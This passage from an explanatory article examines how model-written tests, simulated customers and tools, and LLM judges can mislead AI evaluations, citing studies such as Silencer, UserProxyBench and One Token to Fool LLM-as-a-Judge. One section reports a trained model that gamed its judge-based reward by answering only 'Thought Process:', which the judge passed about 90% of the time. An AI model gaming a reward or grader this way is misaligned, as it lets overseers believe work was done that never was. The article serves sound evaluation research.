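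Later critics found more problems with the questions than this suggests. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 forum post, reports that models responded very differently to model-written and human-written questions in the same category. Some model-written questions were low quality or contained hallucinations, and others did not draw different responses from different models. The human-written questions in the same dataset also had quality problems.

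The crowdworkers' approval is compatible with the critics' complaints, because a person can agree that a label fits a question without knowing how a model's answer would change if a human had worded the question. In *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking?*, Dev worries most about false negatives, where faulty questions make an unsafe model look safe and its developer releases it.

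### Questions that suit their author

A model can also write questions that happen to suit its own abilities. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) made this into a game for six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In each of 50 rounds, every model wrote a piece of code, a question about its output and nine wrong options. Software ran the code to get the right answer, and then all six models, including the one that wrote it, tried the question. The prompt encouraged each model to write questions that it could answer and its competitors couldn't.

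At first the models misjudged even their own level. GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 wrote questions that were too easy for themselves, while the other three wrote questions they couldn't answer. Most got closer to a suitable level as they saw the results of earlier rounds. Claude Haiku 3.5 never wrote a question it could answer reliably enough to pass a later filter.

That filter kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. Among the remaining questions, GPT-4o, Gemini, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4 each did better relative to their competitors on their own questions than on any other model's, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. The filter accounts for some of this, because it selected questions that the models writing them tended to get right. The result is therefore weak evidence that models deliberately favour themselves. It is better evidence that checking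 whether a model can answer its own questions, a common precaution, can tilt the test in that model's favour.

The model that writes the questions doesn't have to be the strongest one, however. Gould and colleagues gave questions written by the four weaker models to Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as well. The questions separated the two stronger models, and the ranking stayed about the same when those two later added their own questions. The weaker models could write such questions because they didn't have to know the answers, which came from running the code.

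### When one model writes the question, the answer and the grading rule

The risk is greater if the model that writes the test also writes the answer key. Suppose a strong model writes a test item for the retailer, whose policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery. The customer ordered a lamp on 1 March, received it on 5 March and asks to return it on 2 April.

The author mistakenly counts from the order date, gets 32 days and writes "refuse the return" as the reference answer. The correct count is 28 days, so the shop should accept the return. The author then bases the grading rule on its reference answer, so a reply passes if it explains that the 30-day window has closed. This rule fails a target model that counts correctly and passes one that makes the author's mistake.

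The retailer might ask the author to check the item before using it, but the author could easily count from the order date again and confirm the wrong answer. The question, reference answer and grading rule would then agree only because they rest on the same mistake. A judge from another company might notice the mistake and overrule the reference answer, though it could also be wrong. Model-written marking schemes for proofs carry the same risk.

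Even a few wrong answers in a test's key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 items. Model A resembles the model that wrote the key and gives the same wrong answer on 8 of them, while model B does so on only 1. The two models do equally well on the other 90, so A scores 7 points higher even if B answered more of the 10 correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 90 sound items | 63 | 63 |
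| Correct answers on the 10 items with wrong keys | 2 | 7 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 8 | 1 |
| True score | 65 | 70 |
| Reported score | 71 | 64 |

Model A is really 5 points behind, but the test puts it 7 points ahead.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this effect with seven models, each of which wrote a benchmark that all seven then took. They divided each model's score by the group's average and compared the result with the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own maths benchmark and 0.058 higher on its own language-understanding benchmark.

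To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time. When each model wrote only the answer key to human-written questions, its advantage was 0.092 in maths and 0.055 in language understanding. The advantage was 0.025 and 0.008 when it chose the questions, and 0.021 and 0.006 when it reworded human questions. Wrong keys thus accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in maths and 80% in language understanding. The figures for choosing questions are a little less certain, because the team used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of the human annotators.

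Yuan and colleagues address this by using several models. The other models answer each question, and the model that wrote it reconsiders its answer key after seeing their answers and reasoning. The models also reword one another's questions, and the final benchmark gives less weight to question-writing models whose results disagree with the rest. Together these steps raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but they can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

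A model can have an advantage on a test it wrote, even without an answer key. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. Each model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, was 1.12 on its own benchmark, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's.

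Xu and colleagues then replaced the author model's grades with those of an independent translation metric. Claude's average advantage shrank from 0.55 places to 0.09, so most of it had come from the grading. GPT-4.1's shrank only from 0.29 to 0.24, which suggests that its texts did favor it. The models' writing in these languages was repetitive, and the author model may have handled its own odd phrasing better than its rivals did. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the advantage largely disappeared.

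These figures use the other two models' rankings as the standard, and those models may be biased too. For an English-language test like the retailer's, wrong answer keys are probably a bigger concern than the author's style.

### Tests that are too easy on code

Some model-written tests for code reject correct work, as the defective tests for software repairs mentioned earlier did. Others are so weak that they accept faulty programs.

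*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from a programming contest where solutions had to be fast as well as correct. A method called AceCoder had a model write 16 tests, each with an input and the expected output, and no input had a size above 5. A slow program handles inputs that small easily, but it would have failed on another method's inputs, which had sizes up to 100,000.

The model probably kept the inputs small because it had to work out the outputs itself. Longer tests were more likely to contain errors, and AceCoder's filter removed many of the tests that did. As a result, the test did not cover what the contest required.

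Model-written tests also seem to miss some kinds of bug more than others. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests built mainly from model output missed a far larger share of the bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones. It also found that the tests in LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark, missed errors in models' solutions and so overstated the solutions' quality.

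### Why testers still use them

Despite these faults, model-written tests are useful because people can't write new tests fast enough. Models quickly outgrow existing benchmarks, and people may never write tests for some languages and specialist subjects. Human-made benchmarks can also leak into training data. Yuan and colleagues found that such leaks had inflated some models' scores on the human-made benchmarks. Newly written questions would avoid this problem.

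New questions can also reveal differences between models that an overall ranking doesn't show. In the SKATE game, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Sonnet 3.5, but Gemini answered one question correctly every time, while Sonnet never did.

The bias towards the test's author matters less when that model isn't taking the test, which is usually the case when a strong evaluator tests weak targets. Xu and colleagues had their three strong models write and grade a Bemba translation test for three weaker open models. All three put the weaker models in the same order, except that GPT-4.1's ranking of Qwen3 was somewhat out of line. This arrangement works best when none of the targets is closely related to the test's author.

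The strongest argument for model-written tests is that they can be checked automatically, so no one has to trust the model's answers. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, has a model write a program that generates test inputs. A formally verified reference solution then computes the outputs. Each problem has an average of 246 tests, and together the tests exercise 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. *AutoCode* (2025) similarly generates very large inputs and inputs designed to defeat common shortcuts, so slow or careless programs are less likely to pass.

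VeriContest also checks whether each problem's formal specification rejects bad results as well as accepting good ones. A model writes five plausible but flawed versions of each solution, and the benchmark keeps those that pass some but not all of the tests. Their wrong outputs help test the specification.

The retailer could divide the work in the same way. A strong model would write the customers' messages, and a short program would apply the returns policy to the order dates to produce the answer key. Someone would still have to check that the program counts from the delivery date, but only once. A program like this can't assess whether a reply is clear or polite, so people or a judge model would still have to grade those qualities.

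## Do simulated users and tools do part of the tested agent's work?

Written questions with an answer key can't fully test the retailer's small model, which also has to get information out of customers, look up orders and process returns in the shop's software. Testing these tasks with real customers is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a model simulate the customer, and sometimes the software too.

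Much of the research on simulated customers uses τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, GPT-4 played a customer by following a short script that the tested agent could not see. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

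The agent talks to the customer and uses tools, which are Python functions that read or change a database of orders. When the conversation ends, a program grades the result without using a model. It compares the database with the one correct final state, which for Mei Davis includes a return request for the water bottle and no other change. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

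Using a program to check the result avoids the problems of a model judge. But because the program checks only the result, it doesn't show whether the agent asked for the information it needed or the simulated customer supplied it unprompted.

### A phone number nobody asked for

τ²-bench added a phone company. Suppose a customer writes that his phone has no signal. The agent should ask who he is, the customer should give his name and number, and the agent should then look up his account. In one run, the model playing the customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent could go straight to the account. It still had to fix the phone, but the test could no longer distinguish an agent that would have asked from one that would have forgotten.

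That run comes from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), which scored simulated customers separately from the agent. The study kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks for a phone company, an airline, a shop and a bank. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's script and the general rules for simulators into about six pass-or-fail criteria, then graded the conversations against them. A simulator counted as faithful in a conversation only if it met every criterion.

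The most common failure was premature disclosure, in which the simulator gives information before the agent asks for it. It occurred 480 times in 2,618 scored conversations, although every simulator had instructions to wait. There were 134 cases of goal deviation, such as stopping early or accepting an outcome that the script ruled out. Simulators also made things up. For example, one said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Others skipped an action or withheld information that the agent had requested.

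| Simulated customer | Faithful conversations | GPT-5.5's score | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | $0.014 |

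GPT-5.5's score varied by 15.2 points depending on which simulator played the customer. Overly helpful customers probably explain little of this. On average, the pass rate fell by about 52 points when customers deviated from their goals but by only 4 when they disclosed information too early, and early disclosure sometimes raised it.

In the conversations it passed, GPT-5.5 did less work when the simulated customer disclosed too much. It made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. The simulator broke at least one of its rules in 24.4% of all passed conversations.

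GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for most of the information anyway, which may be why getting it early hardly affected its score. A weaker agent has more to gain. If the retailer's small model forgets to ask for the order number in 20 of 100 conversations, and the customer volunteers it in half of those, up to 10 failures become passes. An agent that always asks gains nothing, so the gap between the two agents' scores shrinks. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so their results can't show whether this happens.

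Their fidelity scores are also somewhat too high. In the phone company tasks, a program could check whether the simulator had carried out the required actions. The simulator missed at least one action in 54 of 658 conversations, but Opus passed the simulator on every criterion in 23 of those 54.

### Simulators compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 models play the same customers. The agent in the main experiments was always GPT-5.2.

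The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The models were also much more polite and wordy than people. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and people wrote messages of three words or fewer 29 times as often. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes.

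The higher scores are clear, but this explanation for them is less certain. UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did, but the agent did worse with it than with people. The researchers attribute the worse results to UserLM-8B's trouble following complex instructions. People also misread their instructions and mistype order numbers, so an agent may do better with a simulator because it meets fewer such mistakes.

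Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) found some evidence that simulated users do part of the tested agent's work. They examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with humans but only 40.0% of those with simulators. The agent was GPT-4o, and they used only τ-bench's retail tasks.

They also compared four models playing the customer on all 115 of those tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

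For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation. On tasks it had completed three times out of five, its success rate fell from 60% to 39.0%. The simulator made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. These errors partly cancelled out in the average over the six levels, which was 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation. The simulation average was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks.

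Chance probably explains part of the result on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of failing it five times in a row, so a researcher who selects tasks with five failures will include some that the agent can sometimes complete. The drop on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way.

### An unrealistic customer isn't necessarily doing the agent's work

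Most of these differences concern realism. In one τ-bench task, a person returning an air purifier answered in fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer in full sentences, needed three. The simulated customer made the conversation easier, but the agent still had to ask for the customer's details, find the order and process the return.

An unrepresentative simulator can mislead testers without helping the agent. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testers would miss this difference if their simulator resembled only the first group.

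A simulator substitutes for the agent when it does something the test is meant to measure, so the same message can be harmless in one test and harmful in another. If a simulated customer volunteers an order number, that spoils a test of whether the small model gathers the information it needs, but it does little harm if the retailer only wants to know whether the model applies the returns policy correctly. Real customers volunteer order numbers too, so even a perfectly realistic simulator can be wrong for a particular test. It is harder to tell when an auditing model that steers a conversation towards misconduct is substituting for the model it tests.

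Simulated users most clearly do the agent's work in coding. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, had models play the users in replays of 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games and other projects. One person wanted an on-screen aiming aid for a computer game and complained that its colour wasn't updating. GPT-5.6-terra, playing this person, told the agent which file contained a programming mistake and what the mistake was, and later dictated code for another fix. If the app then worked, that would be partly due to GPT-5.6-terra's debugging. Across all the sessions, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did.

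The study includes a measure of this kind of help, called *information provenance*. A judge model lists the key pieces of information in each conversation and attributes each to the user or the agent. The measure compares the odds that a piece came from the user in simulated conversations with the same odds in real ones. If real users supply 50% of the information and simulated users 60%, the odds are 1 and 1.5, and the simulator scores 100 × 1/1.5, or about 67 out of 100. The simulator also loses points for supplying too little, since an agent can't be expected to guess what a user wants.

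Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. One asked for a logo and a banner, then called the result "perfect" when the agent supplied only text prompts for making them with another tool. If the evaluation counts satisfied users, this is a false pass caused by misgrading, since the simulator did none of the agent's work.

### When a model plays the software

τ-bench's tools are ordinary code. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets the same error message every time. Writing such tools for many businesses takes a lot of work, so some developers give a model a description of each tool and have it write the replies.

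A language model that simulates a tool can be too lenient. Suppose a small model, acting as the agent, files a return for "the blue bottle" when the shop's software requires a ten-digit item number. The real software would reject the request, but the simulator can infer what the agent meant and may reply that the return is registered, which corrects the agent's mistake.

A model simulating a database may also invent what the agent failed to find. If the agent looks up a mistyped order number, a real database returns nothing, but the simulating model might make up an order that fits the conversation, such as a blue bottle with a sensible price and a recent delivery date. The agent then carries on as if it had found the right order. If the final check relies on the same model's record of the database, it will miss the error.

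In *StableToolBench* (2024), three annotators compared real and simulated replies from 70 tools. They could not reliably tell which were real and tended to find the simulated ones more convincing.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies are also correct. Each of 400 items gave a model the current contents of a database, a tool call and the tool's code. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the database, and the researchers ran the code to get the right answer. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning turned off.

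The models correctly predicted at least 99% of the cases where the database should have stayed the same, but they predicted the new contents correctly in 10% to 23% of the cases where it should have changed. Accuracy fell from 36% to 72% for a single change to no more than 4% for five changes.

The models' errors often did not show in their replies. Among failures that involved three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. In the retailer's test, for example, the agent might read that a return had gone through even though the stock count had not changed.

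The scoring was strict because one wrong field made the whole prediction wrong, and some fields held clock times that no model could have known. But the models had the tool's code, which a simulator working from a description does not have.

These results suggest that simulated tools are more likely to make scores unreliable than to raise them. A good agent may fail because the simulator failed to keep track of a change the agent made. The models also left the database unchanged in all 20 cases where the call should have failed, which is mildly reassuring about malformed requests. But 20 cases are too few to be sure, especially for a simulator that doesn't have access to the code.

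The simulator in *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call before answering it. A program first checks the tool's name, the required fields and their types. A model then looks for contradictions, such as a request about a customer who doesn't exist. The simulator writes a normal reply only if the call passes both checks, and otherwise returns an error.

The researchers compared this simulator with 20 tools from ACEBench, an existing benchmark whose tools run as code. The results matched in 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches occurred because the simulator and the coded tool ran their checks in a different order, such as whether they verified the user's identity first.

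The model's part of the check is harder to get right. In one example from the paper, a call was accepted even though its start date was later than its end date, but a separate judge model caught the error. Castellani and colleagues built the system to train agents, and they consider real or hand-built tools a natural choice for evaluation.

### Keeping the simulator from helping

Executable tools are the simplest safeguard against a tool simulator doing part of the agent's work, because ordinary code doesn't infer what the agent meant. When some tools aren't available, a tester can still limit the simulator's role. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) first looks for a saved reply to the same call, then tries the real tool, and uses GPT-4o to make up a reply only if both fail.

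Fixed rules can also reject bad calls before the simulating model sees them. The rules in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) accept the text "42" where a tool expects a whole number, as real software often would, but reject a true-or-false value. *Gecko* (2026) has a model-based validator with a true positive rate of 100% for each of three models, though this rate doesn't measure how many valid calls it rejects.

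Simulated customers are harder to control, and telling them to hold back isn't enough. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a more detailed prompt to tell GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Across 50 tasks, the share of the customer's words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the 32% for people. But the model now expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall score for resembling them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

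A tester could instead withhold the information from the simulator, so that the simulator can't reveal it. This would suit a test like *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where the agent has to infer a user's preferences from past conversations and behaviour. It wouldn't work for an order number, which the simulated customer has to give when asked.

Testers can restrict which questions a simulated user may answer. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) test agents that turn vague requests into database queries, and they noticed that simulated users sometimes leaked parts of the correct query. In their design, a model first classifies each of the agent's questions as about a planned ambiguity, otherwise reasonable, or improper, such as a request for the answer. The simulator then replies according to the type and refuses improper requests. It still has the correct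 query when it writes the reply, so it could still leak parts of it.

In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), the simulated user may similarly reveal personal information only after the agent has earned it. The retailer could more simply have a program withhold the order number until the small model asks for it.

A tester can also remove information after the simulator has written a message. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) replaces random sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent reads them. This leaves the simulated customer's knowledge and goals unchanged, while asking the simulator to be vague can alter them. The method is designed for training agents, but testers could also use it to measure how much an agent relies on customers who say everything at once.

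Scoring the simulator separately helps testers choose a good one, and the best choice needn't be expensive. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Gemma 31B was more faithful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a tenth of the cost. But such scores can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, such as making it help with debugging or reveal its requirements too early. Four existing sets of measures each detected at most six of these faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with these gaps in mind.

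A more lifelike simulator may also be worse at comparing agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by how satisfied simulated users were and compared this with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall, based on Claude Sonnet 5, produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real-user ranking. A less lifelike simulator based on GPT-5-mini reached 0.67.

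Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend running the full comparison with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the retailer's two candidate models rank in the opposite order when people play the customers, the retailer shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

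## Do judges solve the problem themselves instead of reading the answer?

Suppose the retailer's small model returns a blank reply to the customer who wants to send back the lamp. The answer key is right that the shop should accept the return, but the judge marks the blank reply as correct. The judge may have counted the days itself and passed the reply because its own conclusion matched the key.

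If a judge compares its own solution with the reference answer, the candidate answer doesn't affect the verdict. A judge that did this every time and solved 95% of the items would give every target model a score of 0.95. In the earlier formula, *f* would be 0.95 and *g* would be 0.05, so the factor (1 − *f* − *g*) would be zero and the test couldn't distinguish between models.

Some real judges pass blank replies surprisingly often, though not on every item. It is harder to establish whether this is because they solved the problem themselves.

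### Blank replies marked correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run went wrong. They were training a small model with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which compared the model's answers with reference answers. The small model stopped solving problems, and by the end 94% of its responses were just the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses as correct.

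They then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer. Four were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." Each judge saw a question, one of these responses and the reference answer, and had to reply YES or NO. The standard prompt told judges to reply NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

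The judges should have passed none of the ten responses. Averaged over all ten and five sets of questions, LLaMA3-70B passed 80.6% and Qwen2.5-72B passed 66.8%. The rates were lower for GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and OpenAI's o1 (6.0%).

Most of these judges were good at grading real answers. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The effect on an ordinary test score therefore depends on how often the target model gives an empty reply. If 5 of its 100 replies are blank and the judge passes 88% of blanks, the score rises by about 4.4 points. The risk is much greater when the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards.

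### Evidence that judges solve the problem

Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, passed the fewest empty responses, but it was useless for judging real answers. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters passed many more empty responses. Those with 7 to 14 billion passed few, and the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

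They suggest a different cause at each size. The smallest model may reject a response just because its text looks different from the reference. Slightly larger models may detect loose similarities and accept too many responses, while mid-sized models compare the answers properly. The largest may solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own. The researchers had sometimes seen Claude 4 do this despite its instructions, but rarely saw it in other models.

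Zhao and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to future work. The best evidence for it comes from removing the question from the prompt, since a judge can't solve a problem it can't see. Qwen2.5-72B then passed far fewer empty responses on four of the five sets:

| Questions | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
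| MATH (harder school maths) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (olympiad-level maths) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject (factual and common-sense questions) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions in many fields) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Self-solving would explain the large drops in maths, but it can't explain why the judge still passed half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning, where it had no question to solve.

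### Why self-solving can't be the whole explanation

If judges passed empty responses only after solving the problem, they would pass fewer of them on harder problems. Some judges did, including GPT-4o, whose rate fell from 21.5% on GSM8K to 3.6% on AIME. But LLaMA3-70B, which could solve few problems as hard as AIME's, passed 89.1% of empty responses there, slightly more than on GSM8K, and the much smaller LLaMA3-8B passed 82.0%. The rate also rose for Claude 4, the model the researchers had seen solving questions, from 4.7% on GSM8K to 28.2% on AIME.

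Pass rates also depended on the wording of the empty response. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B passed "Solution" 90.9% of the time but the Japanese word for it 12.9% of the time. A judge that ignored the response and solved the problem would have passed both at about the same rate. The judges also had to reply with a single word, so they couldn't write out the working that helps models so much in maths.

A judge might instead mistake the reference answer for the response. In the standard prompt, the reference answer came right after the response. If the response was just "Solution" and the next line gave the reference answer as 72, the judge could have read both as a finished solution. This would explain why LLaMA3-70B did no better on hard problems, since the misreading doesn't depend on difficulty.

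But this explanation doesn't easily fit the results of the missing-question test. The reference answer still came directly after the response in that version of the prompt, yet Qwen2.5-72B passed almost nothing in maths. Perhaps the judge treats an item as solved only when the prompt contains both a question and a correct answer, and then doesn't check where the answer came from.

Testing judges with wrong answer keys would help distinguish the two explanations. If the key listed 73 when the true answer was 72, a judge that solved the problem should usually reject an empty response, while one that mistook the key for the response should still pass it. Zhao and colleagues did not report such a test. Under either explanation, the target model would get credit for an answer it never gave.

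More recent work shows that judges can make this error even when they don't see the question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave several judges contentless responses to 471 maths problems. Some judges, including Qwen2.5-7B, saw only the reference answer and the response. Qwen2.5-7B still marked "Thought process:" as correct on 86% of the problems, although it was 98.7% accurate on real answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally.

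In Zhao and colleagues' version without the question, the same model had accepted the same phrase on only 12.1% of MATH problems. The two studies used different problems and prompts, and Lyu and colleagues put the reference answer before the response. So removing the question is not a reliable fix, and a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

### When the judge reasons before its verdict

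Zhao and colleagues also let four judges write their reasoning before the verdict, and took the majority of five such verdicts. The table shows the average share of empty responses each judge passed, first with a one-word verdict and then with reasoning.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
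| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning has mixed effects and that testers should use it with caution. But the pass rates with reasoning fit the self-solving hypothesis much better than those from one-word verdicts. With reasoning, all four judges passed fewer empty responses as the problems got harder, and the larger model in each family passed more than the smaller one on every set. This is roughly what would happen if the judges solved the problem, found that their own answer matched the key, and ignored the response.

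LLaMA3-70B's 57.4% on AIME is still more than it could have solved on its own. But it could see the answer key, and may have written steps that led to the answers given there.

### Attempts to stop it

Training was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded examples that another team had used to train a judge. They added 20,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, cut off after the first sentence, and labelled them all as wrong. A typical one contained only the statement that solving the problem required finding the median. Qwen2.5-7B passed 12.6% of empty responses before training as a judge, and 0.1% after training on the combined set. Its agreement with human graders rose from 0.80 to 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

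But most of the improvement came from the original examples. The other team's judge, which started from the same model but was trained without the truncated solutions, passed only 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, cutting the highest pass rate for any one response on any set of questions from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Telling the judge not to solve the problem is easier but less reliable. The prompt for General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, includes this instruction, yet the model accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 66.8% of MATH problems, and a full stop on only 1.3%. Zhao and colleagues did not test the model without the instruction, so the instruction may still have helped somewhat. The prompt also includes an instruction to reason step by step, which may have encouraged the model to solve the problem anyway.

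Removing the question from the judge's prompt is easy when the answer is a number, but the judge often needs the question to grade other answers. If a customer asks which of two lamps is cheaper and the small model replies "the second one", the judge has to see the question to match that reply to an answer key that names the lamp.

Judges can also do better on real answers when they don't see the question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), removing the question raised a judge's balanced accuracy, which counts both classes of items equally, from 0.645 to 0.790. The paper had predicted a drop of at least 0.10.

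### Newer judges

GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 are now well out of date. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models released in 2026, again without showing them the question. Qwen3.6-35B passed "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone opening brace on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B did not pass any of the responses on more than 1.5% of problems. The newer models are clearly better on the phrase that fooled Qwen2.5-7B, but a check that used only that phrase would have missed Qwen3.6-35B's failure on the brace.

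These two results can't show whether newer judges solve problems themselves, since neither judge had a problem to solve. They also don't cover the strongest closed models of late 2026.

Current judges make few errors on ordinary answers, and those errors include both overly lenient and overly strict grades. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash made 13 errors with the basic prompt, all too lenient, while Claude Sonnet 5 made eight, only one too lenient. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of legal research agents, GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false fails for every false pass, and the Claude and Gemini judges made more than three. These results don't rule out errors on blank replies, since Qwen2.5-7B had also been very accurate on real ones.

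### Grading problems that the judge can't solve

Being able to solve the problem often helps a judge, especially when there is no answer key. In *J-Zero* (2026), a system in which models train themselves, one judge is prompted to work out the answers to maths questions itself and check. This isn't substitution as long as the judge then uses its solution to check what the target model wrote, but an error in that solution can make the grade wrong.

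In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much grading depends on solving the problem. They gave judges two answers to a maths problem, with no answer key, and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge on average, was right 90% of the time on GSM8K but only 61% on MATH. The four best judges recognised more than 95% of cases where both answers were correct, and did worst when both were wrong.

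How accurately the judge and the two models solved the problems explained at least 85% of the variation in how well each judge graded different pairs of models. This isn't surprising, because better models produce more correct answers, which judges are best at recognising.

Judges did much worse when only the weaker model had the correct answer. In some pairings they then chose correctly less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 100% in some pairings where the stronger model was right. Stephan and colleagues infer that judges are biased towards better models, perhaps because those models write more convincingly. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of the text, such as patterns in the parts of speech.

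Judges may also side with the strong model because they make the same mistake, even if style doesn't affect their verdicts. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and many of them probably contain a trap that misleads the judge too. In a head-to-head test against a stronger model, the retailer's small model could lose credit for the items where it did better.

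Stephan and colleagues found that having the judge answer the problem too and taking the majority of the three answers worked better. This is a good method for someone who wants the right answer, but in an evaluation it would be substitution, because the judge's answer would help decide what counted as the target model's answer.

Later work also finds that judges struggle with hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As the models it checked got stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%, presumably because stronger models make less obvious mistakes. So a judge without a key may be too harsh on hard problems and too lenient towards strong models.

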